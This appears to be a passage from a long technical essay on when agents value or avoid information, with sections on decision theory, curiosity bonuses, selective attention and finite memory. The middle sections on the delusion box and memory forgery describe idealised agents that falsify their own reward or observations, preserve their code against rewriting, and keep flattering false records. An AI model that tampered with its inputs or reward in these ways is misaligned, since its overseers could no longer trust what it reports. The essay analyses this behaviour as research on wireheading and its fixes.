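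Suppose you may look into the opaque box before choosing, but have to pay a fee if you would rather not look. This is the version that Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calls Viewcomb. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential agent that cares only about money reasons as follows:

1. If I look, I will know what the box contains. My choice will no longer be evidence about the contents, so I will take both boxes.
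2. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. My expected payoff from looking is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.
3. If I don't look, I will take only the opaque box, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
4. I should therefore pay any fee up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

Good's proof fails for this agent because it assumes that the box is equally likely to be full whether or not the agent looks. Schwarz observes that the resulting error can be large. An agent that is almost sure it will refuse to look and take one box is also almost sure that the box is full. By Good's formula, looking would then be worth nearly $1,001,000, which is far too high because looking would be evidence that the box is empty.

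The evidential agent avoids the information because of how it would act after learning it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) notes that, in a similar case, the agent would rather save the fee and commit its later self to taking one box. Without such a commitment, the agent can predict that its later self will disagree with it whatever the box contains. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) argues that a rational agent should not be able to foresee regretting its decision, and that evidential decision theory violates this principle while causal decision theory does not.

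Evidential agents still end up richer than causal agents in Viewcomb, even after paying a modest fee. Wells replies that the predictor gives evidential agents better opportunities. He therefore designs a problem in which a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor who has foreseen your choice turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and you will take the box for nothing, and off if it holds the bill and you will pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light. Before you choose, you can either look at the light or pay $2,000 not to see it.

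If the predictor never errs and the light is on, paying for the box is conclusive evidence that it holds the cheque, and the agent gains $3,000. Taking the box without paying for it leaves a one-third chance of the bill, so the expected gain is $2,667. If the light is off, the agent loses $3,667 on average if it pays and $4,000 if it doesn't. An evidential agent that looks at the light will therefore pay in both cases and lose $2,000 on average. It would lose only $1,000 on average if it paid $2,000 not to look and then took the box without paying for it. A causal agent looks, takes the box without paying for it and gains $1,000 on average.

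In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed defends evidential decision theory. He argues that Wells's example can yield four different decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each.

### Causal agents can refuse too

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory. It does if the decision to look is not itself evidence about the state. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that a causal agent may refuse a free observation when the decision to look is such evidence.

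*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) presents a simplified version of Maher's example. A psychologist predicts whether you will look into a white box. If he predicts that you will, he leaves a coin heads up in a black box. You can bet that this coin shows heads, with a utility of 1 if you win and −2 if you lose. Suppose his predictions are right 90% of the time, and you start out unsure whether you will look, so heads has a probability of one half.

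If an agent looks, its decision to look will raise its probability of heads to 0.9, and it will bet. But looking can't affect the coin, so an agent that follows causal decision theory still uses a probability of 0.5 when deciding whether to look. At that probability, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the agent prefers not to look and not to bet. If it could control its future choices, it could look and still decline the bet. Maher proves that causal decision theory never advises an agent with such control against a free observation.

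Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows that we can also avoid this objection by ruling out any action that would look worse than an alternative on the supposition that the agent takes that action. Supposing that you look, heads has a probability of 0.9, so looking and betting is worth 0.7 and the objection no longer applies. Under plausible assumptions, this rule never forbids free evidence, but in some other problems it forbids every action.

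### Paying for better news

The philosopher David Lewis objected that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think Newcomb's problem does not prove it, because an agent can have other reasons to take one box. They offer a case in which no later choice depends on the information.

John's captors have tossed a coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

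If John doesn't pay, the red light means torture is 90% likely. If he is the sort of person who pays, he may have rigged the light earlier, so it is weaker evidence and the probability is between 50% and 90%. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, although paying doesn't affect the coin. This would still be true if he could bind his later self, because his later self has nothing important to decide. Yet John's utility function doesn't count his beliefs either, and he pays only because he evaluates actions by what they are evidence for.

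Isaacs and Levinstein consider this plainly irrational. They acknowledge that their probabilities depend on how an agent should update when it doesn't know what time it is, which is disputed. On one answer, paying doesn't make torture any less likely, so evidential decision theory no longer recommends paying.

### Policies chosen in advance

An agent can avoid most of these conflicts by choosing a policy before it observes anything. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its initial beliefs, then follows it whatever it observes.

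In Viewcomb, such an agent can look into the box without paying and still take only the opaque box, whatever is inside. The predictor probably foresaw this policy, so the agent's expected payoff is $900,000. The evidential agent gets the same amount less the fee. More generally, an agent that chooses a policy can choose one that ignores what it sees, so looking can't lower its best expected utility unless somebody rewards or punishes the looking itself, though the agent may have to disregard the information to get that utility.

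Isaacs and Levinstein discuss two decision theories that lead to similar behaviour. Under cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life, before anyone made a prediction. Under functional decision theory, an agent should consider what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output, both in the agent and wherever somebody else has simulated that procedure. According to both theories, the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Under functional decision theory, John should also keep his dollar, because his procedure has no influence on the coin.

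The obvious objection is that one time in ten the predictor is wrong, and an agent that takes one box whatever it sees then looks into an empty box, takes it, and leaves $1,000 behind. Wells calls this insane, since everyone agrees that a person who can see the box is empty should take both. A defender replies that the choice was part of the policy with the highest expected payoff, and that an agent known to make exceptions would usually have found the box empty. The essay *Can you control the past?* suggests that attractive versions of evidential decision theory need a rule of this kind, in which the agent chooses from a position that "forgets" some of what it now knows. The essay doesn't treat the objection about knowingly taking the lower payoff as decisive.

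## Agents that value their own inputs or their own knowledge

The keeper's utility function depends on what happens to the crop and, in one variant, also on the probability the keeper assigns to frost. A designer could instead make utility depend on what the sensors report, on a score that someone sends the agent, or on how much the agent knows. Each choice changes which observations are worth having.

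### What the utility function applies to

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts utility functions by whether they apply to states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states or its actions. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values a state of the environment. One that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality values its observations, and one that wants only inner peace values an internal state. Whether utility applies to states of the environment or to observations makes no difference in many simple models, where every state produces a distinct observation, but it matters once the agent can change an observation without changing the state behind it.

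Suppose a second display in the greenhouse shows each morning whether frost has damaged the crop. A switch on the wall may fix this display at "no damage", and the program thinks there is a 50% chance that the switch works. The crop keeper loses 10 if frost damages the crop. The display keeper loses 10 if the morning display shows damage. Both lose 1 by heating. A third program, the learner, cares about neither crop nor heating and gains 1 for each bit by which its uncertainty about frost, price or the switch falls. These are the values of three free observations, each on its own:

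| | Crop keeper | Display keeper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Price reading | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test of the switch | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without any of these observations, the display keeper expects to lose 1 whether it heats or uses the switch and leaves the heater off (0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1). If a test shows that the switch works, it can leave the heater off every night and lose nothing. The test has a 0.5 chance of saving it 1, so the test is worth 0.5. Once the display keeper knows the switch works, the frost reading is worth nothing to it, because it has no reason to heat whatever the weather. The crop keeper would still gain 0.8 from the reading.

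A reward is a number that the agent observes along with its other inputs. An agent that values only this number would want to know about any switch that sets it. It can falsify the reward without changing its other inputs, whereas the display keeper has to give up the display.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined a general version of the switch. Their agents resemble AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if only its goal and its evidence limited it.

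In Ring and Orseau's setup, every observation from the outside world passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a short program that can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with anything else. Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do with the box, assuming each has explored enough to be nearly sure that it exists.

The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1, the maximum, and keeps it there. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ its average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if every world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

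$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, a probability of two thirds is enough.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only the first time its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If it can use the box to forge the right observation in one step but needs five steps to produce it without the box, it should use the box whenever $P$ exceeds 1/16.

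The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. Each error rules out at least half the weight of the environments it still considers possible, so it makes about $-\log_2 \rho$ errors in a world it initially gave probability $\rho$, or about 20 errors for a probability of one in a million. The agent can avoid most of these errors by having the box output endless zeros. It needs fewer errors to learn that the box exists than to learn everything else about the world, so it will discover this shortcut first.

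The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future date. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with its history. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, each with a box, that differ in three yes-or-no facts. Observing the facts cuts the weight from 1 to 1/8. A forged observation rules out no worlds and leaves the weight at 1, because the agent wrote the forgery and already knows what it will show. Of the four agents, this is the only one that the box does not permanently distract.

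Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove them as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and concludes only that this version will not use the box consistently. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But the learner in the greenhouse resists the switch only because it does not care what the morning display shows, and for the same reason it will never heat the greenhouse to save the crop.

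### What a deluded agent still needs to see

An agent with a delusion box may still need accurate observations if the world can interfere with it. Ring and Orseau consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that only aims to preserve its own code. It fixes its reward at 1 and uses its other inputs to watch for threats.

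The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't so easily delude themselves and still watch for threats, because they would be forging the observations they need to detect those threats. A prediction-seeking agent will make errors if it looks outside the box, but if it doesn't look, it may not notice a threat until too late. Ring and Orseau expect that a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place before using the box, or pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous. For both agents, the value of observing the real world depends on how long the delusion would last if they didn't.

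### Computing utility on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to make agents avoid the box whatever their goal. The agent first uses its history $h$ of actions and observations to infer a model $q$ of its environment. It then calculates utility from the hidden states of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and $u_q$ gives the utility of that history together with the agent's actions and observations. Hibbard compares this with his belief that his dogs, out of sight in the kitchen, are reasonably happy. He judges their happiness from his model of the house, though he built that model from what he has seen and heard.

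In one of his two examples, the world contains a hidden bit that can change at random only on every fourth step. The agent gets 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the bit. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. It can also overwrite its observation with any value, but according to its model, an overwritten observation carries no information about the bit. The agent expects an average of only 0.5 if it keeps doing this, so it leaves the observation alone.

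The same reasoning applies whenever the agent has to act on a hidden state that it can't predict perfectly. It does better with probabilities close to 0 or 1, and it needs real observations to get them. Hibbard notes an exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and so has no reason to prefer real observations to forged ones.

### The model still comes from observations

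The agent in the example has to learn that the bit and its observation of the bit are separate. It can learn this by experimenting with the box. If it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value returns, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

A greenhouse program that had never touched the switch would lack this evidence. A model with a variable for the display and none for the crop would fit the program's history as well as a model with both. Hibbard's rule picks the model with the highest posterior probability and gives shorter models a higher prior, so it would pick the one without the crop. The program might then link an instruction to prevent crop damage to the display variable, in which case it would try to control what the display shows instead of protecting the crop.

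Hibbard recognises that the designer must describe the goal before the agent has a model, and that the agent must later match that description to something in the model it learns. The description may match nothing, or several things. He argues that designers know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there, but leaves the matching method to other research. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a utility function of this kind must take the whole history as its input, because the model does. New evidence can therefore change how much utility the agent assigns to events from long ago.

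In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers the worry about inaccurate models by saying that they cause simpler and more serious failures than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. That is true, but an agent that survives such an error is likely to notice it, because its predictions fail. A display keeper's predictions about the display, however, can all come true while the crop dies.

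*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports the core of Hibbard's proposal. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world, and not on any delusion, has no incentive to delude itself, while an agent whose utility depends on received reward has a strong incentive to do so. Hibbard objected that his utility functions differ in spirit from those in the paper's argument. The paper also identifies the risk that an agent that learns its utility function from evidence may shift the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

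### How to measure knowledge

Designers have also tried making knowledge the whole goal, though they still have to decide what counts as knowledge. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduced an agent that needs no reward from a teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible.

Let $w_\nu$ be the agent's probability that $\nu$ is the true environment, and $\nu(o)$ the probability of observation $o$ in that environment. The agent's overall probability for $o$ is the average $\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$. The information gain from $o$ is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the environment before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. A single observation can have a negative gain. When the sensitive frost alarm rang, for example, it raised the probability of frost from 0.2 to one third and left the keeper more uncertain than before. But the expected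 gain is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_o \nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}.$$

The knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA maximises the mutual information between the environment and the observation. This equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each possible environment's predictions and the agent's own, which is why the name includes "KL".

An earlier design, Shannon-KSA, maximises surprise instead, with utility $-\log_2 \xi(o)$. Its expected utility from one observation is the entropy of the agent's own prediction, which has two parts:

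$$H(\xi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] + \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu).$$

The second part is noise, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. Suppose a valve in the greenhouse either always leaks or never does, with equal probability. The program can check it with a gauge that is always right or with one that is right 90% of the time. It can also watch a television that shows one of 256 pictures at random.

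| | Expected surprise | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate gauge | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Gauge that is right 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Television | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 |

Shannon-KSA would watch the television forever, while KL-KSA would ignore it and read the accurate gauge. A third design, Square-KSA, has utility $-\xi(o)$ and makes the same mistake as Shannon-KSA, because each picture on the television is so improbable. The knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau tested with the delusion box was a Square-KSA. Their environments were deterministic programs, in which an agent can be surprised only by something it does not yet know.

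*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents eventually behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, but that noise distracts the surprise-seeking agent in random environments. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking agent, KL-KSA, learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps, because a trap would leave it with less to learn.

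### Knowledge-seeking agents in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran these agents in small mazes and averaged the results over 50 runs. An agent sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, and one tile in the maze gives a reward three times in four.

The experiments used two sets of hypotheses. In the first, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA then stayed at the dispenser, whose irregular rewards were the only remaining source of surprise, while KL-KSA wandered at random. In the second set, the agent was also uncertain about the layout. All three agents explored more, KL-KSA considerably more than the other two. In one run, KL-KSA came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered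 over 90% of the maze by step 440.

According to the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes the same software, one motive for building such agents is that they don't need an arbitrary utility function, because knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen a set of hypotheses and a prior. That choice made a large difference in the experiments, where two agents with the same formula, in the same maze, had different things to learn because their designers had left them uncertain about different things.

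The greenhouse learner gained one bit of information from each day's price because its designer included the price among the things to learn about. KL-KSA values only information about which environment it is in. If it already knew that high and low prices were equally likely each day, and that no day's price depended on another's, it would gain nothing from reading the price, just as it would gain nothing from watching random images on a television.

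### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy television

Practical reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, rarely have knowledge as their only goal. Many add a curiosity bonus to the reward so that the agent explores even when rewards are rare. This changes the agent's utility function, and a larger bonus changes it more. If the crop keeper received a bonus of $\beta$ per bit about the day's frost or price, the frost reading would be worth $0.8 + 0.72\beta$. The price reading would be worth only the bonus, $\beta$, because the keeper never sells tomatoes. With a bonus above about 2.9, a keeper that could take only one reading a day would always choose the price.

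Large neural networks cannot calculate information gain exactly, so designers often use prediction error instead. A network predicts the next observation, and the agent gets a larger bonus the further the prediction is from the truth. This works when errors come from ignorance, but not when they come from randomness. If a pixel on a television is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the network trains. An unexplored corridor gives a large error at first and almost none after a few visits. The agent therefore stays interested in the television after it has lost interest in the corridor.

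In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly than without the television, though it sometimes succeeded after enough training. Researchers have since tried to separate errors caused by ignorance from errors caused by noise. In 2022 Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict how much of its own error would come from noise, and subtracted this from the bonus. For the random pixel, the bonus becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In 2025 Zhibo Hou and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for improvements in its predictions. Its predictions of the pixel never improve, so it again gets no bonus for watching the television. In their tests, the agent explored more of a noisy maze than agents with earlier bonuses.

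Both corrections bring the bonus closer to information gain, but they depend on what the network can learn. A pattern too complex for the network produces a steady error, as noise does, so the agent will lose interest in it. Neither correction stops the agent from receiving a bonus for learning irrelevant things. An agent could keep receiving one as long as it was getting better at predicting the plot of a television series.

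An agent can limit this by pursuing knowledge only some of the time. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp, an algorithm that normally maximises expected reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The designer can lower the threshold over time. Unlike AIXI, this agent eventually does about as well on average as the best possible policy, whichever of its hypothesised environments is the true one.

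### When something can alter the agent's memory

The delusion box changes what an agent sees. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study environments that can change what it remembers. At each step, the environment supplies the agent's entire memory, which may be either a true record of its past actions and observations or a forgery.

An agent that always acts the same way on the same record can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken each recorded action. If it would not have taken one of them, the record is false. But a careful forger can evade this check by repeatedly letting the record grow by ten steps, deleting the last five, and changing the final observation that remains. The agent would still have taken every recorded action, even though the forger has deleted half of the agent's past.

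A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could fool a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent any number of times. The agent's behaviour there eventually becomes predictable, so a forger can write a complete false record that includes the actions the agent would have taken. They argue that a forger could fool a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely often, because if its actions were predictable, it would never discover what the other actions do and would fail to learn its environment. They add that a full proof would have to rule out forgeries made by systematically transforming a true record.

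Acting at random can help an agent that can't detect the forgery. Suppose the environment gives the agent the same memory at every step and rewards it only when its action differs from its second action. A deterministic agent always takes the same action and is never rewarded, while an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin is rewarded half the time.

### Which records are worth protecting

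Whether an agent should protect a record depends on how much the record adds to its utility. Suppose the crop keeper stores an accurate frost reading, and something flips the stored bit before evening with probability $e$. A flipped bit does the same harm as the earlier fault that made the keeper believe the opposite of what the display showed, so a lock that prevents the flip is worth $2.6e$, or 0.26 when the chance is 10%. If $e$ is between 0.31 and 0.69, an unprotected bit is too unreliable to use, so the lock is worth the reading's full value, 0.8. Above 0.69, the lock's value falls again, reaching zero when the bit always flips, because a keeper that knows this can read the bit the other way round.

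The crop keeper has no reason to protect a record of the price. It also has no reason to protect a record of the frost if it can look again in the evening without losing any utility. The display keeper has no reason to protect either record once it knows that the switch works. An agent may also neglect a valuable record because its model leaves out the danger. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent that doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or hardware may tend towards very risky behaviour. Such an agent calculates that $e$ is zero, so it places no value on a lock.

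If an agent's utility depends on its memory, the agent may have reason to falsify that memory. Orseau and Ring's formula for an agent that knows its memory can change applies the utility function to each new memory state. If a record of an undamaged crop gives that agent a utility of 1, it gets as much utility from writing the record as from saving the crop. The agent should then protect records that give it high utility, whether or not they are true, and let records that give it low utility disappear.

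A knowledge-seeking agent could have a similar incentive, depending on how its designer adds up what it learns. Suppose it gains 1 unit of utility for each bit it learns and loses nothing when it forgets. It could check whether the valve leaks, erase the answer and check again the next day, for a total of 30 in a month. If forgetting a bit instead subtracts 1, the total can never exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. The agent then has reason to keep what it has learned, even if no decision will depend on it.

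## How selective attention and memory affect learning

An agent uses its beliefs and its utility function to decide what is worth noticing, and what it notices determines its later beliefs. If it wrongly believes that something doesn't matter, it may never look at the evidence that would correct that belief.

Suppose the greenhouse program could note the wind direction every evening for a month and compare it with the next morning's frost damage. Taking the notes would lower its utility by 1 in total. If wind helps to predict damage, knowing this will raise the program's utility by 100 over its lifetime. If not, it will add nothing. The program should take the notes if it puts the chance that wind matters above 1%. If it puts the chance at 0.5%, it shouldn't take them, even though it will miss a net gain of 99 if wind does matter. Its memory will then never contain anything that could change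 its estimate.

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) contrasts rational inattention, where the agent already knows what is worth attending to, with the inattention of an agent that still has to learn what matters. The loss from rational inattention can't exceed the cost of attention, but an agent that still has to learn what matters can lose any amount, even if attention costs very little.

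### A variable the agent never records

Schwartzstein (2014), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, models an agent that repeatedly predicts a yes-or-no outcome from two variables, $x$ and $z$. It always notices $x$, but it notices $z$ only if it thinks the probability that $z$ helps to predict the outcome is above some threshold, which is higher for a busier agent. Otherwise it stores a blank in place of $z$. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it treats "blank" as one more value that $z$ can take, without considering what the missing value might have been.

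Although $z$ matters in the model, an agent that starts below the threshold stores only blanks for it, so $z$ never seems to vary. With no evidence in memory about whether $z$ matters, the agent stays below the threshold permanently. An agent that starts above the threshold can fall below it after misleading early data. Schwartzstein proves that, with a fixed threshold, every agent eventually either always notices $z$ or never does.

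Ignoring $z$ also distorts what the agent believes about $x$. Schwartzstein's 2009 draft gives the example of a student who learns to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, whatever their occupation. These are the shares of the student's encounters:

| | Professor | Not a professor |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 25% | 25% |
| During recreation | 10% | 40% |

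If the student never notices the setting, he will find that professors are friendly in 10 out of 35 encounters (29%) and other people in 40 out of 65 (62%). He will conclude that being a professor makes people less friendly, and more data will make him more certain. A student who recorded the setting would learn that occupation makes no difference to friendliness.

Such errors have limits. The student's forecasts have to match the frequencies he records, so he can't go on believing that professors are almost never friendly. If his threshold varies at random, he will sometimes notice the setting even though he doubts that it matters, and he will eventually learn the truth. This may take a long time, depending on how poorly he can explain his observations without the setting, which is not the same as how biased his forecasts are.

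Schwartzstein takes the threshold from psychology rather than deriving it from expected utility. His agent considers whether $z$ matters, but not how much it would gain by knowing $z$.

### Seaweed farmers and pod size

In Hanna and colleagues' model, payoffs determine what a farmer attends to. He works many plots for two seasons and has to set many inputs. He assigns each input a probability of mattering, and attending to an input lowers his utility by a fixed amount. If he ignores an input, he sets it at random and doesn't remember the settings. His plots then contain a useful experiment, but he can't learn from it because he can't match the settings to the harvests. The model predicts that experienced farmers will go wrong only on inputs whose settings they can't describe, and that a summary of their own results will help them.

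Hanna and colleagues tested this with seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pods, attach them to lines in shallow water and harvest them after 35 to 40 days. The 489 farmers surveyed had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. 99% could say how far apart their lines were, but 86% couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size.

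The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and tracked how each group grew. For the other 52, they planted a wider range of sizes and also compared two distances between pods. From the results, they estimated how much each farmer's income would rise with a better pod size:

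| Change in pod size | Median predicted gain in income |
|---|---|
| From the farmer's average to the best of the farmer's own sizes | 7% |
| From the worst to the best of the farmer's own sizes | 23% |
| From the farmer's average to the best in the wider range | 38% |

Nearly all the farmers had an opinion about the distance between pods, and they were already choosing it well. They used about 15 cm on average, which was better than 20 cm for 80% of those tested.

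The farmers had access to all the raw data, but taking part in a trial did not significantly change their pod sizes compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each participant a table showing which size had done best. Two months later, the average weight of participants' pods had risen by about 7 grams relative to the control group's. Pods had averaged 106 grams before the study. The share of participants who reported changing their methods was 16 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. In the control group, 11% reported a change.

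The survey is strong evidence that the farmers had not noticed pod size. The evidence that summaries changed their behaviour is weaker. The 7-gram increase is significant only at the 10% level, and is not significant at that level when the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The increase does differ significantly from the effect of the trial alone. But every participant received a summary, so a delayed response to the trial would look the same as a response to the summary. The income gains are predictions, since the researchers did not measure income afterwards.

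The larger gain in the wider trial suggests that some farmers had never tried their best pod size. A summary of past harvests can't help those farmers find it, because they have to produce new data by trying other sizes.

### When it pays to experiment

Choosing between a familiar action and an uncertain one is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In the two-armed version, the agent picks one of two machines each time and sees only that machine's payout.

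Suppose the greenhouse program has a familiar method worth 1 every night. A new method may be good or bad. If it is good, it succeeds half the time and is worth 4 when it does, for an average of 2. If it is bad, it never succeeds, so it is worth nothing. One success therefore proves the method is good. The program gives each night 0.9 times the weight of the night before, so a gain of 1 on every night after tonight is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

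Let $p$ be the probability that the new method is good. Trying it tonight changes expected utility tonight by $2p-1$. With probability $p/2$ the trial succeeds, and the program then gains 1 on every later night. If the program would give up after a failure, one more trial is worthwhile when

$$(2p-1) + \frac{p}{2}\times 9 \ge 0,$$

which holds if $p$ is at least 0.154. A program that cared only about tonight would need $p$ to be at least 0.5.

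If $p$ starts at 0.4, each failure halves the odds that the method is good:

| Failures so far | Probability that the method is good | Change in utility tonight | Expected gain on later nights | Value of one more trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.71 | 0.64 | −0.07 |

The program should try the new method, try again if it fails, and give up after a second failure. This plan gives it an expected utility of 12.05, compared with 10 if it never experiments. It doesn't need a curiosity bonus to do this, because all the value of a trial comes from later decisions.

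A new method that fails twice is probably bad, and the program is right to stop using it. But a good method fails twice in a row a quarter of the time, and one in seven programs that give up has abandoned the better method. The program never corrects this mistake, because using the familiar method provides no evidence about the new one.

Giving more weight to future nights reduces this risk. If the program gave each night 0.99 times the weight of the one before, it would continue until $p$ fell below 0.019. It would try the method up to six times and abandon a good one only once in 64 cases. Two programs with the same prior and the same payoffs per night can therefore end up with different beliefs because one gives the future more weight.

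### Learning causes by intervening

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents that are unsure what causes what. In their model, an action sets some variables and lets the agent observe others. The agent values an action by its expected immediate utility plus the discounted value of acting optimally later with updated beliefs. They define a steady state as one in which the agent's action is best given its beliefs and the action's results never change those beliefs.

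A steady state can depend on a false belief. In one example, a fictional tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members are certain the sun would not rise otherwise. Given their beliefs, performing the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0. The sun rises every day, as they predict. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they are certain they would learn nothing from skipping it.

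If they had some doubt, the test might be worthwhile. Suppose a day with sunrise is worth 10 without the ritual and 9 with it, because the ritual takes effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, learning that the ritual is useless would be worth 100, while a day without sun would lose them 9. They should skip the ritual once if they think the chance that it is useless is above about 8%. Below that, the false belief would last even though they were open-minded and valued information correctly.

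Some wrong beliefs lead to actions that expose them. In another example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a utility of −1 instead of −2. People breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and his utility is −5. He had assigned zero probability to an increase in snakes, so he has to adopt a different causal model, and he withdraws the bounty. The tribe is also certain of something false, but its best action produces no evidence against that belief.

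Halpern and colleagues prove that, in a world without randomness, the agent always reaches a steady state if the true model is one it could come to believe. With randomness, it may keep changing its mind. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two levers works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually work 50% of the time. If the agent keeps pulling the right-hand lever, the odds it gives to that lever being better grow by half after each success and fall by half after each failure. One success and one failure together lower the odds by a quarter, so the agent eventually switches to the left-hand lever, where the same thing happens. It will switch back and forth forever, because it never considers that the levers might be equally good.

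The paper also outlines an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It estimates how likely each action is to surprise it and what a surprise would be worth. It would try actions for the sake of surprise mainly when its familiar options are poor. The paper illustrates these ideas with constructed examples and doesn't test them on real agents.

### The error limit for finite memory

An agent may notice the right things and experiment enough but still fail to learn because it can't store what it has seen. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) works out how well an agent with $m$ memory states can decide between two hypotheses from an endless series of observations.

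Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 (coin A) or 0.4 (coin B). After each toss, the agent updates its memory state and guesses which coin it has. An agent that counted every toss would almost never be wrong in the long run. With $m$ memory states and prior probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the lowest long-run error rate the agent can approach is

$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{p_A\,p_B\,r^{m-1}}-1}{r^{m-1}-1}.$$

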